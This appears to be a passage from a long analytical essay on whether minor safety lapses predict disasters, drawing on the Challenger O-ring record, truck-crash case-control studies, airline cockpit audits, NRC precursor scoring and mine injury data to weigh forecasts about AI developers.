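In a Montana State University analysis of all 23 flights, the estimated odds of damage to a ring roughly triple with every 10°F of cooling. Under the fitted equation, each ring has a 2.5 per cent chance of damage at 75°F, 26 per cent at 53°F and 82 per cent at 31°F.

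A damaged ring does not necessarily destroy a shuttle, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also estimated the risk that a joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and at least 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is especially uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch.

Adding the undamaged flights thus made the warning stronger, as adding unharmed companies would if few of them turned out to have lapses.

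But the undamaged flights show the danger of cold only if someone sorts them by temperature. A NASA summary lists erosion in 6 of 171 joints of this type and adds that the main ring had sealed in every joint that engineers examined. Such figures make the joint look dependable when they combine warm and cold launches. A comparison set has to separate cases by the suspected condition, so someone has to suspect that condition first.

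### What tracing one accident can show

Writers disagree about who made the mistake on the night of the teleconference. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* defends the Thiokol engineers, who had recommended against launching. They had asked for the temperatures of earlier launches but did not have them, so they could not have drawn the full plot. Instead, they argued from the traces hot gas had left on two flights. At 53°F, gas had got past the main ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. At 75°F, it had left a smaller, light grey mark. The engineers inferred that cold rubber sealed more slowly and let more gas through. One engineer objected that gas had got past the rings on both the hottest and the coldest flight, which was hard to answer without figures for the other flights.

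The engineers who opposed the launch were right, and they reached their conclusion by tracing a physical process in two cases. Political scientists call this method process tracing. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett, in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), defend it as a way to check each link between a suspected cause and an outcome in a single case. David Collier, Henry Brady and Jason Seawright made a related reply to King and colleagues in 2004. They distinguish the rows of a data set from observations about how an outcome came about, and argue that a few observations of the second kind can be strong evidence. For example, a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints on the gun does not need to compare the victim with a sample of people who were never shot.

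The Presidential Commission traced the *Challenger* accident to a joint in the right-hand booster. Hot gas escaped through the joint at launch, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight. The Commission found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. When engineers tested the design in 1977 by filling a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, the joint opened slightly, although the designers had expected it to close. The rings that sealed the joint therefore had to spring into a widening gap within a fraction of a second. In August 1985 Thiokol reported from its own tests that a ring's ability to spring back depended on temperature.

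Each link has its own evidence, so the conclusion is stronger than the 23 flights alone could support. Unlike tests on the rubber itself, the flight record leaves open the possibility that something other than cold caused the pattern. For example, technicians pumped gas into the joints to check them for leaks, and the Commission connects that check with erosion of the rings.

Process tracing can also show that a lapse contributed to a disaster. In January 1978, a NASA engineering manager sent his superior a memo warning of gas leaks and "catastrophic failure" if the joint did not seal properly. A year later he sent another, which called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to him, and NASA kept flying with a joint that had the faults he described. Even a strong correlation between ignored memos and accidents would not establish that ignoring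 these memos contributed to this accident.

Links that run through people's decisions are usually harder to prove. In the weeks before the Challenger launch, staff marked the O-ring problem as closed in NASA's tracking system. Managers later said that this was an error, and that because of it nobody raised the problem as an open item at the preflight review. But NASA had already launched several shuttles while the problem was open, so a correct entry might not have stopped this launch.

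Disaster histories also include facts only loosely connected with the accident. When NASA chose a contractor in 1973, its evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, which seems ominous now. But the selection officials also praised the double O-rings as an innovation that "increased reliability". If the shuttle programme had had no accidents, a historian would presumably have quoted the praise.

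### Real mechanisms that seldom end in disaster

Even a proven mechanism can be a poor basis for a forecast. The flight records in *Case study*, a textbook chapter on *Challenger*, list damage to O-rings in the boosters' nozzles or in the joints between segments on 12 of the 23 flights. All 12 returned safely, so a prediction that any shuttle with damaged rings would be lost would have been wrong 12 times before it was right. The damage also did not build up steadily. Inspectors found the deepest erosion ever seen in the joints between segments after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981.

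Much the same applies to the cold. If the risk at 31°F was close to the 13 per cent that Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley give as a minimum, about seven such launches in eight would have succeeded. Launching was still reckless even though disaster was the less likely outcome, because a one-in-eight chance of killing seven people is far too high.

The path from an office lapse to a disaster usually has more steps, and each is less certain. Suppose a skipped review lets a serious fault through one time in ten, and such a fault gets past later checks one time in five and then causes a disaster one time in twenty. One skipped review in 1,000 would then lead to a disaster. An investigator who traces that disaster backwards will find that every step occurred, and can truthfully report that the skipped review contributed.

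Likewise, Nguyen and colleagues' reconstruction of the sequence of failures in the Hugging Face breach can support detailed claims about how that attack became possible, but not an estimate of how likely a repeat is.

Knowing the mechanism helps a forecaster decide what to compare. The Challenger engineers had reason to ask about launch temperatures because they suspected that cold rubber sealed badly. A mechanism found at one company is also some reason to worry about another that uses the same equipment or leaves its agents similarly unmonitored. How much to worry depends on what other protections the second company has and how often they work.

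### Theories built on opposite outcomes

Scholars of dangerous technologies have disagreed for decades about whether good management can prevent disasters, partly because they started by studying different outcomes. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in unforeseen ways, and so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. In his view, such systems will eventually have accidents, even if rarely, however well people manage them. If Perrow is right, small faults are present on most ordinary days as well as before accidents, so finding some at a company does little to predict when it will have an accident.

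In the 1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their cases were navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and PG&E's electricity operations. They watched daily routine instead of analysing accidents, and credited the good records to constant training, backup staff and equipment, and close attention to small errors.

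The group had no unreliable organisations to compare these with, the same gap as in Porter's study of successful nations. PG&E later appeared in the disaster literature too, because of the San Bruno explosion. The explosion happened in its gas business, which the Berkeley researchers had not studied, but it shows the risk of labelling a whole company reliable based on one part.

It is hard to refute either theory with a single case. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that even major accidents have not always been enough to disprove a theory of safety, because people interpret them in hindsight to fit what they already believed. A supporter of the Berkeley group can say that an organisation that has a disaster was not really a high-reliability organisation, while a follower of Perrow can say that one without a disaster has been lucky so far.

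In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to decide between normal accident theory and high reliability theory by studying near-disasters. He chose the American nuclear arsenal, which seemed to support high reliability theory because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and searched the records for times when it had come close to disaster. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

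Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, partly because safeguards such as the alarm had created some of the danger. The finding is more persuasive because he chose a case where the rival theory should have done well. But a near-disaster can support either theory, since the alarm system failed but the officer on the runway did not. Sagan also had no equally thorough search of another organisation to compare with his search of one arsenal. He showed that a record without catastrophes can hide serious trouble, but not how often such trouble ends in catastrophe.

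Near-accidents are more numerous than accidents. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that after a single accident it may be hard to tell whether an earlier condition was a precursor or a coincidence. With many near-accidents, analysts can look for patterns. American pilots report near-accidents to a confidential national system. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. They found this danger without working back from a disaster, but the data did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents.

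The reports are much less useful for measuring how common a danger is. Pilots choose whether to file them, and some file mainly because a report gives them limited protection from penalties. Tamuz therefore warns that changes in the number of reports are not a reliable sign of changes in flight safety.

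## Looking for the same lapses where nothing went wrong

People seldom report a mistake that did no harm, so incident reports are a poor guide to how common lapses are when nothing goes wrong. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) asked the operators on one shift at a Dutch chemical plant to keep confidential diaries. The plant was unusually good at reporting, with about two reports a day from some 200 employees, and nobody risked punishment for filing one. Over 15 working days, 21 operators recorded 33 occasions when they had corrected their own mistakes. They would have reported only three of these through the plant's ordinary system. Their typical reasons for not reporting the others were that the mistake had left no consequences or held no lessons, and none of them mentioned fear or shame. Yet the operators judged that these mistakes could have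 done as much harm as the incidents people normally reported.

Researchers in trucking and aviation avoided this problem by inspecting trucks and observing flights directly. The American nuclear regulator still starts from reports, but estimates how close each reported fault came to causing an accident.

### Crashed trucks and trucks passing the same spot

For two years in the 1980s, police officers in Washington State inspected large trucks that had crashed on the state's interstate highways. For each crash, researchers also picked three trucks at random from the traffic at the same place and time of day one week later, and officers inspected those too. *Crash involvement of large trucks by configuration* (Stein and Jones, 1988) reports this case-control study, whose odds ratios do not depend on how many comparison trucks the researchers included. The design also accounts for exposure, since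 a truck that spends more time on a road is more likely both to crash there and to be picked for comparison.

*Defective equipment and tractor-trailer crash involvement* (Jones and Stein, 1989) reports that 77 per cent of the tractor-trailers that crashed had a defect serious enough for a citation, as did 66 per cent of the comparison trucks. The likelihood ratio is 77 divided by 66, or about 1.2, so finding a defect hardly changes the odds that a truck will crash. Someone who had read only the crash files might conclude instead that defects caused most crashes.

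Officers can also place a truck "out of service", meaning it may not move until someone repairs it. They found defects this serious on 41 per cent of the crashed trucks and 31 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. A rate of about 30 per cent seems to have been normal at the time, since *Gearing Up for Safety* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) gives the same figure for states that tried to choose trucks for inspection at random.

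Trucks with brake defects had about one and a half times the crash risk of trucks without them, and for steering defects the risk was at least double. Because these figures compare trucks that had the defect with trucks that lacked it, they overstate how much a forecaster learns from finding one. Brake defects turned up on 56 per cent of the crashed trucks. If we treat the relative risk of 1.5 as an odds ratio, about 46 per cent of the comparison trucks had them too, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Steering defects turned up on 21 per cent of the crashed trucks and at most about 12 per cent of the others, so their likelihood ratio is at least 1.8.

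A newer study, *Crash Risk Factors for Interstate Large Trucks in North Carolina* (Teoh, Carter and colleagues, 2016), found larger differences. It compared 197 trucks in crashes that injured or killed someone with 197 others, each matched to a crashed truck of the same type, travelling in the same direction within five miles of the crash site at a similar time. The researchers told officers to pull over the third eligible truck that passed, so that they wouldn't pick out trucks that looked neglected.

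| Violation | Crashed trucks | Comparison trucks | Likelihood ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vehicle defect | 73% | 50% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Any out-of-service defect | 39% | 15% | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Brakes, any defect | 42% | 35% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Brakes, out of service | 19% | 8% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Tyres, out of service | 14% | 2% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Driver's hours or logbook, any violation | 13% | 18% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

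The odds ratios use only the matched pairs in which exactly one truck had the defect, because the other pairs don't help distinguish crashed trucks from comparison trucks. For out-of-service defects, 60 pairs had a defect only in the crashed truck and 13 had one only in the comparison truck, so the odds ratio is 60/13, or about 4.6.

Minor brake defects were nearly as common on trucks that got home safely as on trucks that crashed, and the small difference could be due to chance. Serious brake defects were more than twice as common on the crashed trucks. Violations of driving-hours and logbook rules were less common among drivers who crashed, though this too could be chance. An auditor who added up all the violations on each truck would have mixed informative violations with others that carried little or no information.

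Brake defects also mattered mainly in crashes that bad brakes could plausibly cause. Among trucks that ran into another vehicle, 26 of 50 had a brake defect, compared with 11 of their 50 comparison trucks. Among trucks that another vehicle hit, 25 of 70 had one, compared with 30 of their 70 comparison trucks. The samples are small, and the odds ratio of 8.5 for the first group could be anywhere from about 2 to 37. But we would expect this pattern if bad brakes cause collisions, and it would be hard to explain if brake defects were only a sign of a careless owner.

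The figures for tyres are less trustworthy because a crash can damage a tyre. Of the 86 trucks that another vehicle hit, 14 had out-of-service tyres, while none of their comparison trucks did. Worn tyres can hardly explain why other drivers ran into these trucks, so inspectors probably counted some damage from the collision as a defect. The inspection form had a code for crash damage, but officers also used it for violations that a crash could not easily cause, such as paperwork violations, so Teoh and colleagues did not rely on it in their main analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which supported the study, gives the same caution about tyres and lights in its summary for the public, *Safety defects and long hours contribute to large truck crashes* (2016).

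The number of defects found on a truck can depend as much on how thoroughly it was inspected as on whether it crashed. In 1990 a federal team inspected the brakes of tractor-trailers in five states especially carefully. *A Rationale for Establishing the Period of Validity for CVSA Truck Inspection* (Gillespie and Kostyniuk, 1991) reports that the team found out-of-service brake defects on 52 per cent of the trucks without a current inspection sticker, while routine inspections nationally found them on 22 per cent. Gillespie and Kostyniuk attribute the gap to the thoroughness of the inspectors. If the careful team had inspected only crashed trucks, and routine officers only the others, brake defects would have appeared 2.4 times as common among crashed trucks even if the two groups were identical. This false difference would be as large as the real one for serious brake defects in North Carolina.

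Gillespie and Kostyniuk also note that defective trucks may have more accident-prone drivers. In that case, repairing the trucks would not prevent the crashes, though a defect would still help predict them.

### Errors on ordinary flights

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal airline flights and record what the crew does. According to *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), Continental Airlines hosted the first audit to record both errors and outside hazards, in 1996. Crews take part voluntarily, and nobody can discipline them for what the observers see. The observers record an error whenever something the crew does or fails to do departs from the crew's intentions or the airline's expectations, whether or not it leads to trouble.

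*Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) reports results for three airlines. A "threat" there is a hazard from outside the cockpit, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction from air traffic control. An error has consequences if it leads to another error or puts the aircraft in a riskier position than necessary, for example by leaving it short of fuel or on an unstable approach to the runway. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

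| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats per flight | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Errors per flight | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors with consequences | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Errors with consequences per 100 flights | 15 | 48 | 18 |

If errors occurred at random, these averages would mean that 58 per cent of flights at airline A had at least one, 85 per cent at B and 92 per cent at C. The true shares were probably a little lower, because errors tend to cluster on the same flights. Even so, an investigator would have found at least one error to report on most flights that landed safely.

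Ranking the airlines by how many errors their crews made would also have put them in the wrong order. Airline C's crews made nearly three times as many errors as airline A's, but about the same number had consequences. Airline B's crews made fewer errors than C's, but almost three times as many had consequences. C's flights met very few threats, which may explain part of the difference.

Some errors are more informative than others. Helmreich and colleagues distinguish deliberate violations, such as skipping a required checklist, from slips, misunderstandings, lack of skill and poor decisions. In later audits, flights with a deliberate violation had an average of 3.9 unintentional errors, compared with 2.1 on flights without one, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation. Crews with more violations also handled more threats badly and got the aircraft into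 risky positions more often. The number of threats was about the same on all the flights, so harder flights don't seem to explain the difference.

This is some of the better evidence that a small lapse can reflect how a team works more generally. A crew that skips a checklist may be careless in other ways, or may miss the mistakes the checklist would have caught. But Helmreich and colleagues caution that violations can also mean a procedure is badly designed. At one airline, deliberate violations made up 17 per cent of errors in one fleet and 53 per cent in another, so it would be misleading to describe even a single company as having one attitude to rules.

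The audits cannot show how much any kind of error raises the risk of a crash, because none of the observed flights crashed. The Texas group had watched about 3,500 flights by 1999, far too few to expect an accident among them. Comparing the audits with accident investigations does not solve this, because the two count errors differently. An investigator names an error only if it seems to have contributed to the crash, while an observer records every error. Helmreich and colleagues say that investigators have implicated crew error in around two-thirds of air crashes, whereas 85 per cent of safe flights at airline B and 92 per cent at airline C probably had an error. Comparing these figures directly would wrongly suggest that errors make flying safer. Crews may also behave better with an observer behind them, so the audits could understate errors on ordinary flights.

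### Scoring faults at nuclear plants

Accidents that damage a reactor core are so rare that neither design would work well for nuclear plants. Since 1979, the Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has instead calculated how likely core damage was once a particular fault had occurred. Plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns, and NRC staff first screen out the reports that clearly have little bearing on core damage.

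For each remaining event, analysts use a model of the plant that sets out the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. They set the equipment that failed to "failed" and leave everything else at its usual reliability. If something disturbed the plant, such as a storm that cut its outside power supply, they treat that disturbance as certain, and the model gives the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If there was only a hidden fault, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, counting at most one year.

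Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 50, and a crew left without any power fails to save the core one time in 20. If a storm cuts the outside supply while one generator is broken, the probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. With both generators working, it would have been one in 50,000. Now suppose the generator is broken for five weeks and there is no storm. If the plant loses outside power once in 50 years on average, the chance of losing it during those weeks is about one in 500, so the broken generator adds a risk of roughly one in 500,000. The same fault therefore scores about 500 times higher if it coincides with a storm.

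The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor at one in 1,000. The broken generator would qualify if it stayed broken for five weeks, even if no storm came, but not if someone repaired it within two. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) defines a precursor much more broadly, as any condition or event that precedes and leads up to an accident. It says that a high threshold can miss dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one can overwhelm analysts with false alarms. It also says that a precise threshold may be impossible for a new technology that has no quantitative risk model.

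In the first review, covering 1969 to 1979, Minarick and Kukielka examined about 19,400 reports and classed 169 of them as precursors, less than 1 per cent. The programme has logged several hundred more precursors since. One accident in the 1970s, at Three Mile Island, melted much of a reactor core. Treating every reported fault as a sign of disaster would have produced more than 19,000 false alarms.

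One of the highest scores of recent decades went to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at six in 1,000, based on the combined effect of the hole, cracks in the lid's nozzles, and weaknesses in the emergency cooling system, which debris could have clogged. That is six times the threshold for a significant precursor, but a plant in that condition for a year would still most likely have avoided core damage.

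Staff at the plant had missed chances to find the hole earlier. Workers had seen acid deposits on the lid in 2000 and had not removed them all, and rust particles kept clogging the filters of an air monitor. Leaks of boric acid were a familiar nuisance at plants of this type, but no other American plant was found to have comparable corrosion. The leak was thus a common lapse that became very dangerous at one plant, and analysts could not use the model to score the danger until someone had found it.

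These scores are estimates that depend on the model's assumptions, not observed frequencies. The National Academy of Engineering singles out the assumption that failures are independent. In the example with two generators, the second is assumed to fail one time in 50 whatever happened to the first. But if the first broke because the plant had neglected maintenance, the second might fail one time in five, and every score would be ten times too low. People who say that a lapse reveals a weak safety culture have this kind of shared cause in mind. A model that treats faults as unrelated leaves out that possibility, so a low score does not rule it out. Records of precursors can help to test for it. If two faults occur together more often than the model predicts, they probably have a common source.

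### From one truck to a whole company

In these studies, the more informative lapses either removed a protection against the accident in question, as serious brake defects and broken generators did, or occurred alongside other failures in the same crew, as deliberate violations in the cockpit did. Minor brake defects and logbook violations did little to distinguish trucks that crashed from trucks that didn't. A count that weights every lapse equally will be dominated by the most common kinds, which are often the least informative.

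But the studies compared individual trucks, flights and plants, and an informative lapse can lose its value when we ask only whether a company has ever had one. In North Carolina, 15 per cent of the comparison trucks had an out-of-service defect. At that rate, a company with 20 trucks has a 96 per cent chance of having at least one defective truck on any given day. At twice that rate, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Almost every company of that size would have a serious defect on record, so we would need the rate per truck to tell the safer companies from the less safe ones.

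The lapses were also close in time to the accidents they might have caused. Officers found the brake defects on the truck that had crashed, and observers recorded skipped checklists and the crew's other errors on the same flight. A bad brake is dangerous because the driver may need it in the next mile. The forecast about AI developers relies on lapses that occur much longer before any disaster, so testing it requires records of the same companies over many years.

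## Following every company forward in mining and aviation

A cohort study starts with a fixed population, records lapses, and then follows every member to see which fail. Unlike a case-control study, it measures the risk of failure directly.

American mines suit this method because every mine has to report its injuries, most dangerous incidents and working hours, whether or not anybody dies there. The reports go to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, and researchers have used them to test an old claim that small accidents foretell large ones.

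### Heinrich's triangle

The claim goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many conclude that a company that reduces its minor accidents will reduce its major ones in the same proportion.

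Nobody can check Heinrich's estimate. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) reports that he could not find the original research, and that a co-author of the book's fifth edition told him he had worked only from the earlier editions. Those editions describe the 330 accidents differently. In the first, they all have the same cause. In the second, they are "similar" and "of the same kind", and in the third they also involve the same person. Heinrich did not explain the changes. He did not mention until the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, that the estimate came from more than 5,000 cases. If his ratio held, more than 4,500 of these must have been accidents without injury, and Manuele doubts that anyone had kept files on so many.

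The top of Heinrich's triangle is major injuries, and he counted as major any injury that an employer reported to an insurer. At the time, that covered nearly everything beyond first aid. The triangle therefore contains no information about deaths or disasters, although people who cite it often take its top to be a death or a serious injury.

Manuele also cites American insurance figures comparing 1999 with 2003. The frequency of injury claims under $2,000 fell. It fell only about a third as much for claims between $10,000 and $50,000, and about a fifth as much for claims above $50,000. This counts against the idea that small and large injuries fall in proportion, although large claims did become less frequent. Employers who had merely stopped reporting cuts and bruises could also have produced much the same figures.

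Even an accurate ratio of minor to major injuries would not show whether minor injuries at a company foretell a major one there. Suppose an industry has 2,900 minor injuries and 100 major ones each year. The ratio is 29 to 1 whether the major injuries happen at the companies with the most minor ones or only at companies with none. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, instead asked whether a mine's incidents in one year predict a death at the same mine in the next.

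### One year's injuries and the next year's deaths

Yorio and Moore used MSHA's records from 2000 to 2012 to study the 27,446 mines that had been active for at least two consecutive years. Nearly three quarters produced stone, sand or gravel, and a fifth produced coal. MSHA's accident file lists a mine only if it reported an incident that year. Yorio and Moore found the other active mines in a separate register and entered them with zero incidents, so the data include all the mines without incidents that a history of disasters would leave out.

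Deaths were rare. Over the 13 years, 574 mines, about 2 per cent of the total, had at least one year with a death. Of these, 505 had one such year, 52 had two, 11 had three, five had four and one had six. That makes 668 fatal years out of roughly 215,000 mine-years (one mine operating for one year), or about 0.3 per cent.

Of the 574 mines that had a fatal year, 69 (12 per cent) had at least one more. By comparison, only 2 per cent of all mines ever had a fatal year. Some mines may have been badly run, but some were much bigger than others, which could also explain the difference.

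MSHA sorts non-fatal events by how much harm they did. A near miss, in these records, is a dangerous event in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire that burned for more than half an hour or a partial roof collapse. The table compares mines that had a death the following year with mines that did not. It gives the average number of events per mine, and then the average rate per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

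| Events in the previous year | Per mine, no death followed | Per mine, death followed | Per 200,000 hours, no death followed | Per 200,000 hours, death followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Injuries costing working days | 0.53 | 5.48 | 1.70 | 3.62 |
| Other reportable injuries | 0.26 | 2.66 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Near misses | 0.12 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 1.21 |

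Mines that were about to have a death had ten times as many injuries causing missed workdays as other mines, mostly because they were larger. Per hour worked, they had only about twice as many.

Near misses were still nearly seven times as frequent when counted per hour. But *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports that 73 per cent of the near misses were roof falls, which happen in underground mines. Underground mining is dangerous in many ways, so the near misses may partly have indicated which mines were underground. Yorio and Moore's models did not adjust for the type of mine.

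### How size can imitate a warning

Differences in size alone can make a mine's injuries appear to predict later deaths. In an invented example, 1,000 small mines have 10 workers each and 100 large mines have 500 each. Every worker at every mine has a 2 per cent chance of an injury and a one-in-5,000 chance of dying each year, and what happens in one year has no effect on the next.

| | Small mines | Large mines | All mines |
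|---|---|---|---|
| Mines with an injury this year | 183 | 100 | 283 |
| Their risk of a death next year | 0.2% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Mines without an injury this year | 817 | 0 | 817 |
| Their risk of a death next year | 0.2% | – | 0.2% |

Across all the mines, those with an injury are 17 times as likely to have a death the following year. Yet all the mines are equally dangerous to work in, and among the small ones an injury makes no difference to the risk. Size is a confounder. It increases both injuries and deaths, so injuries look like a warning of deaths even though they are unrelated to how well anyone runs the mine.

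Researchers can deal with this by comparing mines of similar size or by adjusting for size in a statistical model. Yorio and Moore estimated each odds ratio with and without an adjustment for hours worked. The first four rows below give the change in the odds of a fatal year for each additional event in the year before. The last three group mines by the number of working days lost or restricted through injury and compare each group with mines that had none.

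| In the previous year | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Each permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Each injury costing working days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Each other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Each near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1–16 days lost | 2.55 | 0.95 |
| 17–100 days lost | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 days lost | 17.34 | 2.69 |

After the adjustment, ordinary injuries and totals of 16 or fewer lost days no longer measurably predicted deaths. Disabling injuries, near misses and large totals of lost days still did, but far less strongly than before. Hours worked predicted deaths better than most of these measures. In the model used for the first four rows, a mine with ten times the hours of another had about six times the odds of a fatal year.

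These odds ratios apply to a very low base rate. A mine of a given size might have a 0.3 per cent risk of a fatal year if it lost no working days to injury the year before. If it lost more than 100 days, its risk would be about 0.8 per cent, so about 99 in 100 such mines would have no deaths the next year.

Moore and colleagues treat the unadjusted and adjusted figures as upper and lower limits on how well injuries predict deaths. They reason that hours worked affect both injuries and deaths, so adjusting for hours may also remove some of the injuries' own predictive value. That is fair, but the adjusted figures are much closer to what we want to know, because employing many people is not a sign of a weak safety culture. A forecaster who doesn't know how big the mines are could reasonably use the unadjusted figures, since mines with many injuries do have more deaths, but counting the workers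 would provide much of the same information.

The adjusted figures in the first four rows also allow for the other three kinds of event. Mines with many injuries that led to lost working days tended to have many that did not, so a model that includes both kinds can't easily separate them and may understate the importance of each. The figures for lost days could be too high, because Yorio and Moore tried several groupings before choosing the ones they report.

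Comparing the average severity of mines' incidents instead of their number can reduce the problem of size, since a large mine doesn't automatically have worse incidents. Mines that averaged more than ten lost working days per incident had 3.2 times the odds of a fatal year of mines whose incidents led to no lost days. After adjustment for hours worked, the odds ratio was 1.64. For mines that averaged some lost days but no more than ten, the adjusted difference could easily have been due to chance. Severe injuries therefore seem to help predict later deaths in a way that minor ones don't.

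This makes sense given how miners get hurt. According to Moore and colleagues, haulage vehicles accounted for 29 per cent of deaths and other machinery for 19 per cent. Those two categories also accounted for 39 per cent of permanently disabling injuries, but only 21 per cent of injuries that cost working days. More than half of the injuries that cost working days came from handling materials or from slips and falls, and handling materials is not among the ten leading causes of death. A mine could therefore cut its injury count substantially by teaching people to lift properly, without making its haulage trucks any safer.

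Yorio and Moore conclude that mines can reduce the probability of a death by reducing minor incidents. Their results don't establish this, because an injury can help predict a death without having the same cause. They do reject the idea of a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents, and they show that whether a triangle appears depends on how the researcher sorts the injuries. When injuries were sorted by MSHA's categories, those that led to no lost working days predicted deaths slightly better than those that did, the opposite of what Heinrich's theory implies.

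Their study also mainly covers accidents that kill one person. It counts a mine-year as fatal whether one person died or many, so the 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia has the same weight as an accident in which a truck crushed one worker. With so few explosions of that kind in 13 years, the results cannot show whether injuries foretell them.

### Broken rules instead of injuries

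Every event in that study was an incident in which something collapsed, caught fire or hurt somebody. Many of the recorded lapses at AI developers are broken rules or promises that involved no accident. Mine inspectors record breaches of safety rules separately from incidents, as citations. The law requires them to visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, so a mine without citations has still been checked for violations.

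In *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety*, Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) analysed nearly 940,000 citations at about 13,000 mines between 2003 and 2010. The average mine received 11 citations a year in the first three years and 14 a year after that. According to MSHA, between 27 and 32 per cent of citations and orders in each year from 2005 to 2011 were for hazards reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness.

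The number of violations depends heavily on the kind of mine. Schmidt reports in *Industry, MSHA both helping safety improve* that underground coal mines made up 5 per cent of American mines in 2011 but received 49 per cent of the violations, or roughly 110 for each underground coal mine and six for each of the others. More frequent inspections and more dangerous work probably each explain part of the gap. Ranking mining companies by their violations would therefore mostly identify the ones that mine coal underground.

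Yorio, Willmer and Haight compared each mine's citations in one year with its injuries in the next. They adjusted for the number of employees, the average hours each worked, and the mine's injuries in the year of the citations. Increases in enforcement predicted fewer injuries, with reductions ranging from negligible to 18 per cent depending on the type of enforcement. If citations were simply a sign of bad management, we would expect mines with more citations to have more injuries. Yorio and colleagues suggest that what the inspectors cited mattered more than how many citations they wrote or how large the fines were.

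Citations are a poor test of whether lapses foretell accidents, because a cited mine must correct the hazard, and some mines may have become safer as a result. Holding earlier injuries constant may also have hidden part of the effect of bad management, since a badly run mine would probably have had more injuries in the earlier year too. The study therefore doesn't show that violations are harmless. But an outsider who sees a long list of violations that inspectors found and the company fixed cannot assume that something worse will follow.

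Data on 9,004 American factories from 2016 to 2020, published in July 2026, help to separate how well a lapse predicts accidents from the effect of correcting it. In the year after an inspection by the federal workplace safety agency, a factory's accident rate was about 2 per cent lower, whether or not the inspectors found a violation. Isolated violations were not significantly associated with later accidents, but factories where inspectors found violations repeatedly over several years had higher accident rates.

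The simplest explanation is that most factories respond to an inspection, and the few that keep breaking the rules afterwards are more dangerous than the rest. Selection could also contribute. Federal inspectors visit every mine but not every factory, so a factory can accumulate repeated violations only if inspectors keep returning, and they may return because it has accidents. Accident rates were lower after planned inspections and those that followed a referral, but not after inspections prompted by workers' complaints.

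The factory results suggest that a forecaster should pay more attention to what a company did after someone pointed out a lapse than to the lapse itself. But the results concern ordinary workplace accidents, not rare disasters.

### Airlines with more incidents and fewer deaths

If small events predicted large ones in aviation, the airlines with the most non-fatal accidents should also have had the highest risk of passenger deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), which covered major American airlines (those with annual revenues above $1 billion) from January 1990 to March 1996.

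They measured danger by the probability that a passenger who picked one of an airline's flights at random would die on it. To calculate this, they added up the share of passengers killed in each fatal accident and divided the total by the number of flights. A crash that killed every passenger counts as 1, and one that killed a fifth of them counts as 0.2. This avoids treating a crash as three times worse because the aircraft carried three times as many people.

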